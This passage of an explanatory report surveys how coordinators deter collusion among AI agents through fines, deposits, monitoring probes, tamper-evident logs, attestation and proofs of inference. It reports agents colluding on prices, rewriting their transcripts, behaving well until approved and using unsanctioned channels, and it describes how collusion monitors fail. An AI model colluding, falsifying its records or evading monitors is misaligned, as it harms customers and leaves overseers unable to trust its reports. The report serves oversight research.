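A platform dealing with these agents might gain little from selling the top spot in a list but a lot from selling faster message delivery. Neither simulation tests this. The agents in Microsoft's market did not learn from earlier rounds, and Affonso's platform and sellers learned to exploit a formula. When Affonso removed the formula's biases, the extra harm from combining the two sides fell from 19.7 points to 0.7.

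### Evidence from real people

Studies with real people suggest that victims of collusion might not notice it, though these studies did not test collusion itself. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents bought and sold belongings for 69 of the company's employees. They made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, without needing anyone's approval. In parallel runs, Anthropic randomly gave some people a weaker model. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. Yet people rated the two models' deals as equally fair. Of the 28 people who had each model once, 11 preferred the weaker one's deals.

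A disappointing deal does not show that an agent has been disloyal. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), agents traded books for employees after chatting with each one for about five minutes. Given two books, the agent correctly predicted 61% of the time which one its employee would prefer, compared with 50% for guessing. The agents traded well, and the results fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about the people they represented.

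An AI agent can also steer people towards what a seller wants without clearly leaving them worse off. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes two experiments by Salvi and colleagues with 2,012 participants. People chose sponsored e-books much more often when an AI model promoted the books in conversation than when they appeared in ordinary search results. But when participants could swap their book for a dollar, there was no significant difference between the two groups.

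## How can a trusted coordinator restrain collusion, and does it work?

People harmed by colluding agents often can't tell, so whoever runs the environment is usually responsible for stopping collusion. This trusted coordinator could be the agents' operator, a marketplace or a regulator, and it may leave most of the daily work to software.

### Powers borrowed from the fight against cartels

Idowu and colleagues collected precedents from human markets and suggested how each might carry over to AI agents.

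| Power | Human precedent | Version for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Admit and exclude | The World Bank barred the company Colas Madagascar for two years | Suspend an agent, or allow it only low-value deals |
| Limit communication | The European Commission made container shipping lines stop announcing price rises that did not bind them | Block free-form messages, or show rivals' prices late and only as averages |
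| Observe | Electricity regulators screen bids for suspicious patterns | Log messages and actions, and audit some at random |
| Penalise | The Commission fined a group of truck makers €2.93 billion | Deduct points or money |
| Reward reports | The truck maker MAN revealed that cartel and avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion | Spare the first colluder that reports the others |
| Change the market | A fourth French mobile operator broke up its three rivals' tacit agreement to avoid cheap plans | Bring in new agents, or make agents bid once and in secret |

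Secret bids help because a cartel member can undercut the agreed price and win the contract before the others notice.

Some of these powers are weaker against software. A developer can easily change a banned agent slightly and register it again under a new name, so exclusion works only if the coordinator ties each agent to a person or firm that stays responsible for it. Removing one offender may not be enough, since in *Sticky Collusion* the partner that stayed continued the breach. Limits on communication also hinder honest teamwork and are hard to make complete. OpenAI's agents, for example, exchanged messages through a package store they needed for their work.

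How a coordinator watches the agents affects what it can prevent. *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gosmar and Dahl, 2026) describes a coordinator that sets policy and can quarantine agents or revoke their access, based on reports from monitoring programs called Sentinels. A Sentinel that every message must pass through can block harmful messages, but it slows all the agents down, and the whole system may stop if that Sentinel fails. A Sentinel that only receives copies causes no delay, but other agents may read a harmful message before the Sentinel raises an alarm.

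A coordinator can also publish facts that colluders would otherwise lie about. In an experiment by Nakamura and colleagues, hostile agents spread false claims about whether another agent was available. Other agents came to believe the claims in 8 of 40 cases, but in none of 40 when every agent could see a record of the truth that nobody could alter.

### When a fine deters

Suppose an agent gains 300 a round by colluding, and the coordinator fines it 1,000 each time it detects the collusion. Let G be the gain, F the fine and p the chance of detection in a round. Collusion stops paying when

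p × F > G.

Here p must be above 300/1,000, or 0.3. If the coordinator catches the agent less often than that, the agent still profits after paying its fines.

The gain and the chance of detection have to cover the same period. If the coordinator checks only once every five rounds, the agent gains 1,500 between checks, and a fine of 1,000 would not deter it even if every check succeeded.

False accusations weaken the deterrent as well as hurting honest agents. Let q be the chance that the coordinator wrongly fines an honest agent in a round. Honesty then costs q × F on average, so the condition becomes

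(p − q) × F > G.

If q is 0.05, p has to be above 0.35, and each honest agent loses an average of 50 a round. If the coordinator accuses honest agents as often as colluders, no fine is large enough to deter collusion, because an agent can expect to pay the same fines whether or not it colludes.

A low rate of false accusations can produce many wrongful fines when collusion is rare. Among 1,000 agents of which 50 collude, a coordinator with p at 0.35 and q at 0.05 would fine about 18 colluders and 48 honest agents in a round. Tripling the fine to 3,000 would lower the necessary gap between p and q from 0.3 to 0.1, so a much less accurate detector would be enough. But at the same q, it would triple each honest agent's average loss to 150 a round. Idowu and colleagues warn that agents under heavy sanctions may also give up useful cooperation.

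All of this assumes agents weigh the fine against the gain. Many of the volunteers on OpenAI's message board believed they had already lost their score, so a threat to deduct points would have given them little reason to stop.

Monitors that detect collusion are less reliable than early results suggested. A probe from Rose and colleagues, which uses a model's internal activity to detect collusion, had scored almost perfectly. But when Mohsin and Rahman (2026) tested it in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, it could not distinguish colluders from agents that refused the same instruction to collude. A probe trained on agents' own choices caught 45% of attempts at a false-alarm rate of 1%. If those rates held in every round, a fine of 1,000 would still deter collusion that gained 300, because colluding would raise the expected fine by (0.45 − 0.01) × 1,000 = 440. However, if only one group in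 a hundred colluded, more than two-thirds of the alarms would be false.

Reading internal activity also requires access to the model, which a marketplace may not have for its customers' agents. Gosmar and Dahl tested a Sentinel that reads only messages. Judging by its scores, it caught about 84% of harmful messages. It wrongly flagged 11% of harmless ones. The test covered attacks such as hidden instructions and data theft, but did not measure whether the Sentinel could detect collusion.

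### A public rulebook with automatic fines

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested a coordinator in a market that Lin and colleagues had already studied. Lin and colleagues had seen two firms, each able to supply a different good more cheaply, divide the goods between them without communicating.

The researchers compared three conditions, with 90 runs in each. In the first, the firms tried to maximise profit. In the second, their instructions also prohibited coordinating output, dividing the market and restricting supply, and warned that someone might be monitoring them. In the third, a coordinator enforced the rules. The firms used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash, and each condition had 15 runs for each of the six possible pairings, including those in which both firms used the same model.

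The coordinator works from a public file called a governance graph, which lists the statuses a firm can have and the permitted moves between them. A firm starts as Active. Evidence of collusion moves it to Warning, further evidence moves it to Fined, and persistent coordination can lead to Suspended, which shuts it out of the market for several rounds. Warnings and suspensions expire, and a fined firm can return to Active by behaving competitively for long enough.

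A program called the Oracle builds the cases. It contains no language model and applies fixed thresholds to each round's market data, looking for four signs:

- firms changing their output in the same direction at the same time
- firms' quantities staying close together for many rounds
- one firm dominating the supply of a good
- a firm concentrating on a single good

Another program, the Controller, applies the penalties. It can make only the moves that the graph lists, and it records each one in a log that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. A fine takes 35%, 75% or 100% of the firm's profit for the round, depending on its record, with a minimum of $200. Two clean rounds earn a firm a credit that it can use to reduce its penalty. Before each decision, both firms receive a notice of each firm's status and how to recover.

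The deterrence condition shows how often the Oracle has to catch collusion. If the firms divide this market perfectly, each earns 1,800 a round instead of about 1,444, a gain of 356. A 35% fine on 1,800 is 630, which deters collusion only if the chance of a fine is above 356/630, or about 57%. The 75% fine lowers the threshold to about 26%, and the 100% fine to about 20%. A program that sees every unit the firms produce can easily reach these thresholds.

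Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues put each run in one of five tiers, from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe collusion). The tier depends on how much each firm specialises and how much one firm dominates each good, compared with ordinary competition. Competing firms would devote about 64% of their output to their cheaper good. A run counts as severe if either firm goes above roughly 84%, or if one firm supplies nearly all of a good.

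| Result | No rules | Written prohibition | Coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Firms' total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The coordinator reduced severe collusion from 45 runs to 5, and the average tier fell in all six pairings. The written prohibition made little difference overall. With GPT-5 Mini in both firms, the average tier was higher with the prohibition (3.60) than without it (2.93).

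### Fines or feedback?

The fall in severe collusion is too large and consistent to be chance, but it may overstate how well a coordinator would protect customers. The Oracle acts on much the same measures of specialisation and dominance that determine the tiers. The notices also included advice to "diversify across commodities", and a firm that did so would improve on those measures and lower its tier whether or not customers paid less.

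The tiers can miss a high price. If each firm made half of a monopolist's output of both goods, the run would be in tier 0, even though customers would pay the monopoly price of 70 instead of about 63. The Oracle might still notice that the firms' quantities stayed close together, but the score would not reflect it. Profits fell by 16% under the coordinator, which suggests that customers benefited. However, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues attribute part of the drop to the fines, so the drop doesn't show how much customers gained.

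It is also unclear how much of the effect came from the fines. The written prohibition also banned specialising, but it never changed, whereas the notices gave firms feedback every round. A fourth condition with notices but no fines would have separated the effect of the feedback from that of the fines. If the feedback caused most of the effect, a coordinator could achieve much of it without fining anyone.

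The coordinator acted against at least one firm in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. The frequent fines suggest that the threat of punishment alone wasn't enough. The coordinator also acted in at least 34 of the 43 runs that ended in tier 1, the mildest tier that occurred. Those firms may have changed their behavior after a warning, or the Oracle may have accused firms that were competing normally. The experiment had no group of firms known to be honest, so it can't show how often the Oracle was wrong.

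A real coordinator would know much less than the Oracle, which saw both firms' complete output. The researchers could also calculate the competitive outcome because they had set the costs and the demand. They chose the fines and other settings by testing candidates in the same market, although they fixed their choice before the final runs. A marketplace would have to estimate its sellers' costs and might see only the sales on its own site. With more than two firms, it would also have to work out which ones were coordinating.

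### Warnings, damages and a new competitor

Written prohibitions can work in other markets. Keppo and colleagues told two patient GPT-5-mini sellers to avoid collusion, without explaining how, and their average price fell from $2.31 to $1.04. Each unit cost $1 and the competitive price was $1.47, so the prohibition ended the overcharging but left the sellers with almost no profit. The test had only five runs per condition, and the same model charged about $1.05 without a prohibition when told to care only about the current round.

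GPT-5 Mini may have responded so differently in the two studies because the markets differed. A seller can obey a ban on high prices by charging less. In the market with two goods, the ban covered specialising, which honest firms also do to some extent because one good is cheaper for them to make. A prohibition takes almost no effort to try, but a coordinator should check that it works on the particular task. Keppo and colleagues add that firms have little reason to include such an instruction and that outsiders may be unable to verify that they did.

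Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, compared a warning with two stronger measures. Two DeepSeek-V3.1 agents received the profit-minded instructions from Fish and colleagues in the same market, where a monopolist would charge $1.92. Garra measured collusion with an index that is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price:

index = (average price − competitive price) / (monopoly price − competitive price).

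Without intervention, the agents charged $1.73, which gave an index of 0.57. A warning that someone was monitoring the market lowered the price to $1.58 and the index to 0.24.

In another condition, a program deducted damages from the sellers' profits, based on how high prices were and how much each seller had overcharged so far. The agents didn't know about this rule and saw only their profit after the deduction, but the price fell to $1.51 and the index to 0.08. By the end, the deductions were only about 5% of profit.

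Damages like these grow with the harm, unlike the fixed fine of 1,000 in the earlier example. In an economic model by Harrington that Garra draws on, a fixed fine has no effect on the price that an established cartel eventually charges. Such a fine might stop a cartel from forming, but it gives an existing cartel no reason to moderate its price, because the fine is the same however much the cartel overcharges. The fines in *Institutional AI* are a share of profit, so they also rise with the gains from collusion, but they don't depend on how much customers have overpaid.

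The largest drop came from adding a third seller that picked random prices around $1.47. The two agents charged an average of $1.33, below the competitive price of $1.38 for a market with three sellers. This fits the theorem by Collina and colleagues, in which one seller outside the arrangement limits what the others can charge. But a coordinator would have to find or fund a real competitor, and prices that stay too low could drive honest sellers out.

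Garra used one model and ran each condition only seven times, so the exact prices are uncertain. The order of the results makes sense because damages and a new competitor directly change what the sellers earn, and a warning does not.

### Deposits and rewards for informers

A coordinator can also pay colluders to report each other. In *Breaking the Secret* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), every agent puts down a deposit when it joins and gets it back if it behaves honestly. An agent that reports a collusion plan receives the other colluders' deposits.

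Suppose three agents have each deposited 1,000 and each would gain 300 a round by colluding. The first to report the collusion receives the other two deposits, or 2,000, which is more than it would earn from six rounds of collusion but less than from seven. Each agent also risks losing its own deposit if a partner reports first. Deposits may also discourage banned agents from returning under new names, because each new identity would need another deposit.

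To discourage false reports, the informer must put down a second deposit of 1,000, which it loses if the coordinator rejects the report. A false report against one agent pays only if the coordinator is more than 50% likely to believe it. But the reward grows with the number of agents accused, while the second deposit stays the same. For a report that accuses k others, the break-even chance is 1/(k + 1), so a false report against four agents pays if the coordinator is more than 20% likely to believe it. A coordinator could correct this by raising the second deposit in proportion to the number accused.

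Liu and colleagues simulated ten agents that chose tasks from a shared pool and could collude to take the best ones or block the others. Without deposits, all the potential colluders colluded. A deposit of 1,000 stopped agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, but 63% of those running on DeepSeek-V3.2 still colluded, and stopping them took a deposit of 2,000. When the researchers made the models' output more random, they needed deposits of 3,000 to 4,000 to bring collusion close to zero with every model.

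Deposits worked less well without the reward for informers. With DeepSeek, the collusion rate rose again at very large deposits, reaching 53% at 4,000. An agent that weighed costs and benefits would not collude more when it had more to lose, so the models may not have been reasoning as the theory assumes. The paper's proof that reporting always pays requires far larger deposits, at least half the profit from all the tasks. For 1,000 tasks that paid 100 each, that is 50,000 before costs, which many honest operators could not afford. The smaller deposits seem to have worked because the models responded to the rules, and the proof doesn't guarantee that other models would.

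Retaliation is another problem. The informer signs its report with a ring signature, which proves that one of the ten agents signed it without revealing which. Liu and colleagues conclude that anyone guessing the informer's identity has only a one-in-ten chance of being right. But if only members of the colluding group knew about the plan, they can rule out every agent outside the group. In a group of two, the agent that loses its deposit can tell that the other one reported it.

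The reward also disappears once the collusion has caused harm, so agents can't profit first and report later. Leniency in human cartel cases is more generous, as when MAN received immunity for revealing a long-running cartel. Without such an offer, agents that have long colluded have little reason to come forward. However, Idowu and colleagues warn that agents could take turns colluding and reporting each other to collect rewards.

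Tacit collusion is harder to report, because agents may not know they are colluding and have no plan to hand over. Idowu and colleagues describe a proposal by Banerjee that rewards a price cut instead of a confession. The coordinator promises to compensate the first seller to lower its price for lost revenue, but only if its rivals retaliate. Every seller then has a reason to cut first, and in theory the high price collapses without the coordinator paying anything. This would help only if fear of retaliation keeps the price high, and the evidence for that among language-model sellers is mixed.

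Someone has to decide whether a report is true, whatever the reward. In the simulations by Liu and colleagues, the coordinator accepted every true report and rejected every false one. Their scheme keeps the deposits and rewards in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that pays out automatically, so the coordinator can't withhold a reward after accepting a report. But the contract relies on the coordinator's verdict, and the scheme assumes the coordinator is honest.

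## What can cryptography verify about an agent, and what can it not?

Fines and deposits work only if the coordinator establishes the facts honestly. Cryptography lets other people check some of those facts themselves. The tools that need the least computation show who sent a message, and those that need the most show which model generated it and what input the model was given.

### Signed identities and permissions

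A signature shows which key an agent holds, but another party also needs to know who is responsible for the agent and what it may do. *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (Budzyn, Brodzik and Szczepkowski, 2026) describes a common solution. A trusted issuer signs a credential that lists the agent's permissions, and the agent presents it and proves that it holds the matching key. The other party verifies the issuer's signature and checks a shared register to see whether the issuer has revoked the credential. Permissions last only as long as the task, which leaves a thief little time to use a stolen key.

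*Trust Without Trusting* (Kroehl, 2026) describes a system of this kind that the company MolTrust has run since March 2026. A sample authorisation lets an agent place orders with one shop for three months, at most 20 times an hour and only between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. It also forbids the agent to hand the job to another agent. If an authorisation allows handing over the job, the first agent can't pass on more power than it has.

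A common type of signature takes 64 bytes and almost no computation to check. Signatures designed to withstand quantum computers take 2,420 to 4,627 bytes, which can slow agents on weak connections. Administration is a bigger burden, because someone has to decide who gets a credential and withdraw it in time. In one design that Budzyn and colleagues discuss, a revoked agent can't renew its certificate but can keep using the old one until it expires, unless the other party checks the register. They also warn of agents that behave well until they are approved and then change through an update. An operator can guard against this by approving only the version with a particular hash.

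Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in 2025, uses signatures to protect shoppers. Suppose a user wants running shoes by Friday for at most €120 and won't be there to approve the purchase. The user signs these terms in advance as an intent mandate. A user who is present instead signs a cart mandate, which fixes the exact items and price. In a dispute, anyone with the mandate can check whether the purchase matched what the user approved.

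An agent that paid €150 would have no valid mandate for the payment. But if every shop's agent has settled on €119, a purchase at that price passes every check. The limit may hurt the user if sellers can read it, because they would then know how much they can charge.

### Sealed bids

Commitments solve a different problem, which is that an agent may change its answer after seeing someone else's. Suppose three suppliers have costs of 100, 110 and 120 for the same job. The lowest bid wins, and the buyer pays that bid. Each supplier first publishes

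c = H(name, bid, r),

where H is a hash function and r is a long random number that the supplier keeps secret. After the deadline, each reveals its bid and r, and the buyer recomputes the hash. If a supplier has changed its bid, the result no longer matches c.

Without the random number, a rival could hash every plausible bid and see which one matched. Including the name stops a rival from submitting a copy of someone else's commitment and opening it later with the same numbers.

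If the suppliers compete, the one with the lowest costs can win with a bid just under 110, because both rivals would lose money at that price. Suppose instead that they agree beforehand to bid 150, 160 and 170. Each seals its bid on time and opens it correctly, and the buyer can confirm that 150 is the lowest. All the checks pass, but the buyer pays about 40 more than it would have under competition, and the winner earns 50 instead of about 10.

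Sealing the bids gives one of the others a chance to break the agreement by secretly bidding 149. But when everyone opens their bids, the cartel can see who did so and punish them in the next tender. The buyer could keep the losing bids secret by asking for a zero-knowledge proof that the winning bid was the lowest. That still wouldn't hide a successful betrayal, because the cartel would see that its chosen supplier had lost.

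### Logs that nobody can quietly rewrite

A tamper-evident log applies the same idea to a long record. The log's keeper hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash, called the root, remains. Changing any entry changes the root. To show that an entry belongs to the log, the keeper supplies one hash for each level of pairing. For a log of 70,000 messages, about the size of the July message board, the keeper supplies 17 hashes, or 544 bytes.

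Someone other than the log's keeper must hold a copy of its root hash, or the keeper could rebuild the whole log undetected. People who rely on the log must also compare their root hashes, in case the keeper shows them different versions. Even then, the log can't show whether an entry was true when it was written. If another machine had stored hashes of the original entries before OpenAI's agents changed their transcripts in July, checking the transcripts against those hashes would have revealed the changes, but not a lie that an agent wrote into its transcript from the start.

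In the system Kroehl describes, both parties to a deal sign a record of it, and the company anchors the records on a public blockchain. A second signature is useful when the two parties have opposing interests, because neither would sign a false record that harms it. But two colluders might sign a record of a deal that never took place, especially since such records affect each agent's trust score.

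### Hardware that vouches for a program

An attestation can show that an agent is running the program its operator promised. Some processors have a secure enclave, a protected area whose contents are hidden from the rest of the computer. The processor hashes the program that starts there and signs the hash with a secret key. A customer checks the signature and compares the hash with the expected program's hash. This takes far less computation than mathematically proving that the program ran correctly, but the customer has to trust the processor's manufacturer and trust that the key is still secret.

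In October 2025, researchers showed that they could extract such keys with an attack called TEE.fail, which uses a device placed between a computer's processor and its memory. The memory is encrypted, but the same data always produces the same encrypted text, so an eavesdropper can recognise patterns and eventually work out the keys. According to CyberInsider, the researchers built their equipment for less than $1,000. The Hacker News (2025) reports that they took attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines, and that two other recent attacks had worked only on older DDR4 memory.

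SecurityWeek adds that the stolen keys can undermine attestation on Nvidia's AI chips, so that a model appears to run in a protected environment when it does not. The attacker needs physical access to the machine and, as Schneier (2025) notes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, control of its operating system. OffSeq's *New TEE.Fail Side-Channel Attack Extracts Secrets from Intel and AMD* reports that nobody was known to have used the attack outside the laboratory. Intel and AMD say their products aren't meant to stop physical attacks of this kind.

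An attestation therefore gives better protection against a remote hacker than against the machine's owner. If an insurer profits when its agents wrongly refuse claims, an attestation from a computer in the insurer's own building is weak evidence for policyholders. An attestation from a cloud company that gains nothing from the refusals is stronger evidence.

Even an accurate attestation may omit something that affects how agents behave, such as their memories. In *Sticky Collusion*, agents stopped jointly approving unverified work when Cahyono wiped their memories but kept the same model. An attestation that covered only the program and the model would look identical before and after the wipe.

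### Proving that a model gave an answer

A proof of inference shows, without relying on special hardware, that a particular model produced a given answer from a given input. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives the example of a routing service that secretly swaps in another model to save money. The provider first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and then proves that those weights produced each answer.

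Such proofs are practical because checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose a prover claims that

(1 2; 3 4) × (5 6; 7 8) = (19 22; 43 51),

where a semicolon starts a new row. The last number should be 50. Call the matrices A, B and C. Instead of repeating the multiplication, the verifier picks a random pair of numbers r, say (1, 2), and compares A(Br) with Cr. Here Br is (17, 23), so A(Br) is (63, 143), whereas Cr is (63, 145). The mismatch exposes the error, which could escape only if the second number in r were zero. If r comes from a range of two billion numbers, that happens once in two billion tries.

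Multiplying matrices 5,120 numbers wide in the ordinary way takes about 134 billion multiplications of individual numbers, while the check takes about 79 million. A complete proof system uses more elaborate versions of this check, covers the steps between matrix multiplications, and ties everything to the committed weights so that the verifier doesn't need a copy of them. A zero-knowledge system also masks the values it reveals.

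These proofs have recently become much faster. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) measured GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on ordinary processors. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved the output of models with 30 to 32 billion parameters on one graphics processor. Anthropic's system, FlashProve, handles Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses about 16 billion for each token (the unit of text a model reads and writes). Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the only earlier proof for that model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens.

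| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Hardware | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.8 billion | 16 | 32 processor threads | 526 seconds |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | 4,096 | one graphics processor | 93 seconds |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | 16,384 | one graphics processor | 398 seconds |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 400 billion | 1,024 | one graphics processor | about 9 seconds each, in batches of 24 |

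The last row is less impressive than it looks because, as Solberg points out, FlashProve processes 1,024 tokens but by default proves only one, the model's most likely next token. An optional setting checks every token of a reply by a looser standard. Sable proves every generated token, including the random choices between likely words and where the reply stops.

Proofs are still slow and expensive to produce. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove tokens as to compute them, and FlashProve takes 70 to 95 times as long. Solberg puts the price of proving a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents, so proving 10,000 decisions of that length would cost an insurer $640. Checking a proof takes 19 to 56 seconds on one processor core for Sable, and about 17 seconds for FlashProve.

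An operator could save money by proving only a sample of its agents' answers. It would first commit to all the inputs and answers, and the coordinator would then demand proofs for a random 5%. If each proof took 45 times as long to compute as its answer, the proofs would add a little over twice the computing time needed for the answers alone. A single false answer would have a 95% chance of going undetected, but an operator that faked 100 answers would have a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) of being caught at least once.

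### What a proof of inference leaves out

The provider has to serve a slightly different model from the original, because models normally use arithmetic whose rounding can vary between machines, and an exact proof can't allow for this. Solberg therefore replaces the calculations with whole-number versions. For Qwen2.5-32B, the modified version's first choice of token matched the original's 86% of the time. Modified versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on tests of knowledge and mathematics. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, tries to prove answers from unmodified models, but a run of a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds.

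Each Sable proof also reveals a little of the model, and about 19,000 proofs would be enough to recover all its weights. The method therefore suits models whose weights are already public. FlashProve keeps the weights secret.

The verifier must get the model's commitment from a reliable source, since a dishonest provider could commit to the wrong model and then produce valid proofs of that model's answers. The verifier must also see the whole input because, as Solberg notes, a proof for a prompt with hidden instructions at the start doesn't prove what the client wanted to know.

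If those conditions are met, a proof in the insurance example could show that the approved model had the complete draft in its input when it wrote "approve", which a signature can't show. With such a proof required, the agents in *Sticky Collusion* could not have passed off a summary as a complete log. They could still have received the full log and approved bad work, because a model may not carefully examine a document in its input.

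Keppo and colleagues worried that outsiders couldn't verify whether a seller's agent had been instructed not to collude. Proofs could also show that it had, but the instruction worked in one market and made almost no difference in another.

### Contracts and payouts on a blockchain

A blockchain is a shared record that many computers keep and check, so no party can change it alone. A smart contract stored on it can hold an agent's deposit, block payments above a limit, or release money when it receives a valid proof. Users must trust that the contract's code has no mistakes and that most of the network is honest. The contract also has no direct access to events outside the blockchain, so someone must report them.

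Every operation on the Ethereum blockchain has a fee, measured in units called gas. A simple transfer uses 21,000 gas, while setting up an account with programmable rules uses about 381,000, according to *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026). The paper also reports that only 2 of 13 Ethereum standards written for AI agents were final.

Complicated calculations are too expensive to run on a blockchain, so someone has to do them elsewhere and prove that the result is correct. *DAO-Agent* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to a coordinator that divides a reward between agents. The design relies on the coordinator to finish the job, but doesn't trust it to calculate correctly, because it must prove the result.

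In DAO-Agent, every possible group of agents does the task and commits to its output and score. Each agent's share of the payment is its Shapley value, the average amount it adds to the group's score over every order in which the agents could have joined. The coordinator calculates the shares and proves that they follow from the committed scores. A smart contract checks the proof and pays the agents.

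Generating the proof took about 4 minutes with 4 agents and 12 minutes with 10. Checking it took about 0.4 seconds in both cases. Each added agent doubles the number of groups, so the exact method would soon become impractical as teams grow.

Xia and colleagues report that checking the proof on the blockchain uses only 27,000 gas. This is probably too low, because this type of check normally uses well over 100,000 on Ethereum. At a more typical 250,000, the proof would still save 99% of the gas needed to do the whole calculation on the blockchain for 10 agents. For 4 agents, it would save about a third, not the reported 93%.

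The proof shows that the coordinator used the scores the groups had committed to, but it doesn't show that those scores match the quality of the work, so it can't guarantee fair pay. Agents can also change the scores by choosing when to work hard. Suppose A, B and C each add 2 points to any group they join. If A and B agree that each will do nothing when paired with C alone, each of those pairs scores 2 instead of 4.

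| Group | Score if all work | Score if A and B collude |
|---|---|---|
| Any agent alone | 2 | 2 |
| A and B | 4 | 4 |
| A and C | 4 | 2 |
| B and C | 4 | 2 |
| All three | 6 | 6 |

C now appears to add 2 points when it joins first or last, but nothing when it joins second. Its share falls from 2 to 1.33, while A and B each get 2.33. The coordinator can prove every step of this calculation, and the final project is as good as before.

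If A did this alone, its share would fall to 1.67 and B's would rise to 2.67. A and B therefore profit only by helping each other, much like the two claims agents. Xia and colleagues list collusion as a threat and give a limit on how much a group can gain from it. But for 2 agents out of 10, that limit is at least a fifth of the total reward, enough to double their share if all ten had contributed equally.

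### Why nobody can simply prove that agents did not collude

A proof covers only the statement the prover writes down. Whether a bid is the lowest of three sealed bids depends only on the three numbers, but whether the suppliers colluded also depends on conversations that may have taken place elsewhere, and on what each supplier would have bid without them. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) makes a similar distinction between tasks. A client can delegate a mathematical proof to an agent it doesn't trust, because the result is easy to check, but open-ended research requires either trust or expensive supervision.

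Each supplier could try to prove something close to independence by showing that a known model chose its bid after seeing only the tender and the supplier's own costs. This would rule out a message from a rival in the model's input. But the suppliers' owners could still agree on prices by telephone and then enter false costs that lead the model to bid 150. Even if the costs are true, the models may collude tacitly. The sellers that Fish and colleagues tested charged high prices without exchanging messages.

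A more promising approach is to replace the ban on collusion with a narrower rule that an agent can prove it followed. Budzyn and colleagues propose using zero-knowledge proofs to show that an agent met a declared constraint. The buyer could require each supplier to prove, without revealing the invoices, that its bid is at most 20% above the total of its signed invoices. The three suppliers could then bid no more than 120, 132 and 144, and the buyer would pay at most 120, whether or not the suppliers had talked to each other.

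This rule has a loophole too. If a friendly subcontractor sends the cheapest supplier an inflated invoice for 125, a bid of 150 passes again, although the buyer now has a specific document to investigate. The rule also gives suppliers less reason to reduce their costs.

### What verification adds to enforcement

Several of the incidents of 2026 would have been easier to investigate if each agent had signed its messages with its own key. If OpenAI's package store and the German wiki had required signatures, these would have linked each message to a particular agent and its operator. But agents looking for an unsanctioned channel would probably have preferred a site that didn't require signatures.

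Better evidence also makes penalties more accurate. In a dispute over who approved a draft, or when, signatures and logs can help a coordinator catch more colluders and fine fewer honest agents. They help less when everyone agrees on the facts and the question is whether two similar prices were a coincidence.

The best evidence needs no interpretation. If an agent signs two different final bids for the same tender, anyone can check the signatures and see that it broke the rules. An insurer could create similar evidence with a written rule that agents must open a draft before approving it, and a document server that signs a record whenever an agent opens one. An approval without such a record would then break the rule, even if nobody could prove that two agents had made a deal.

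Proofs of inference could also help with the stricter test from Rose and colleagues, under which agents collude only if they would have acted differently without communicating. An investigator could take the committed model and its exact input, remove the partner's message and rerun the decision. If the answer changed from "approve" to "reject", the investigator could prove that the model produced both answers. The input would have to be on record, and the investigator would have to know which message to remove. The test would cover only one decision, because a different answer would have changed everything that came later.

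Finally, verification can limit fake identities. An agent can create new keys for free, so a hundred signatures may come from a single operator. An issuer can prevent this by giving each person or company only one credential, but must then check who they are. Deposits also help by making each extra identity cost money. Kroehl proposes judging parties' independence by who endorses whom, and limiting the influence of any one party or cluster. That makes invented parties less useful, although the specification is the company's own and its registry still depends on one organisation. None of these checks would exclude the three suppliers, because each is a real company with a real key.

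## When can a cryptographic protocol replace a trusted coordinator?

The tools described so far let others check some of what a coordinator reports. Cryptographers and game theorists have also studied whether agents can replace the coordinator by exchanging messages until each knows what the coordinator would have told it. They call the coordinator a mediator because the agents' messages pass through it. In related work, researchers keep the mediator and use it to stop agents from hiding signals in their messages.

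### Advice that agents want to follow

Suppose two agents share a server, and each must choose at the same moment whether to run its job at full speed or hold back. If both hold back, each earns 4 points. If only one runs at full speed, it earns 5 and the other earns 1. If both run at full speed, the server crashes and neither earns anything. *A Cryptographic Solution to a Game Theoretic Problem* (Dodis, Halevi and Rabin, 2000) starts from a game with these payoffs, known as Chicken.

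If both agents hold back, they do fairly well, but either could gain a point by switching to full speed. If each tosses its own coin to choose its speed, they crash the server a quarter of the time and average 2.5 points. If they toss one coin together to decide who gives way, they average 3.

A mediator can do better. It picks one of three outcomes at random: only the first agent runs at full speed, only the second does, or both hold back. It then privately tells each agent its own part. Each agent averages (5 + 1 + 4)/3, or about 3.3 points, and neither can gain by disobeying:

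- An agent told to run at full speed knows that the other will hold back. It earns 5, the most the game offers.
- An agent told to hold back knows that the other is equally likely to do either. Obeying earns (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5 on average, and disobeying earns (5 + 0)/2 = 2.5.

The advice has to be private. If an agent told to hold back knew that the other agent had the same instruction, it would switch to full speed and earn 5 instead of 4.

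### Two agents without a mediator

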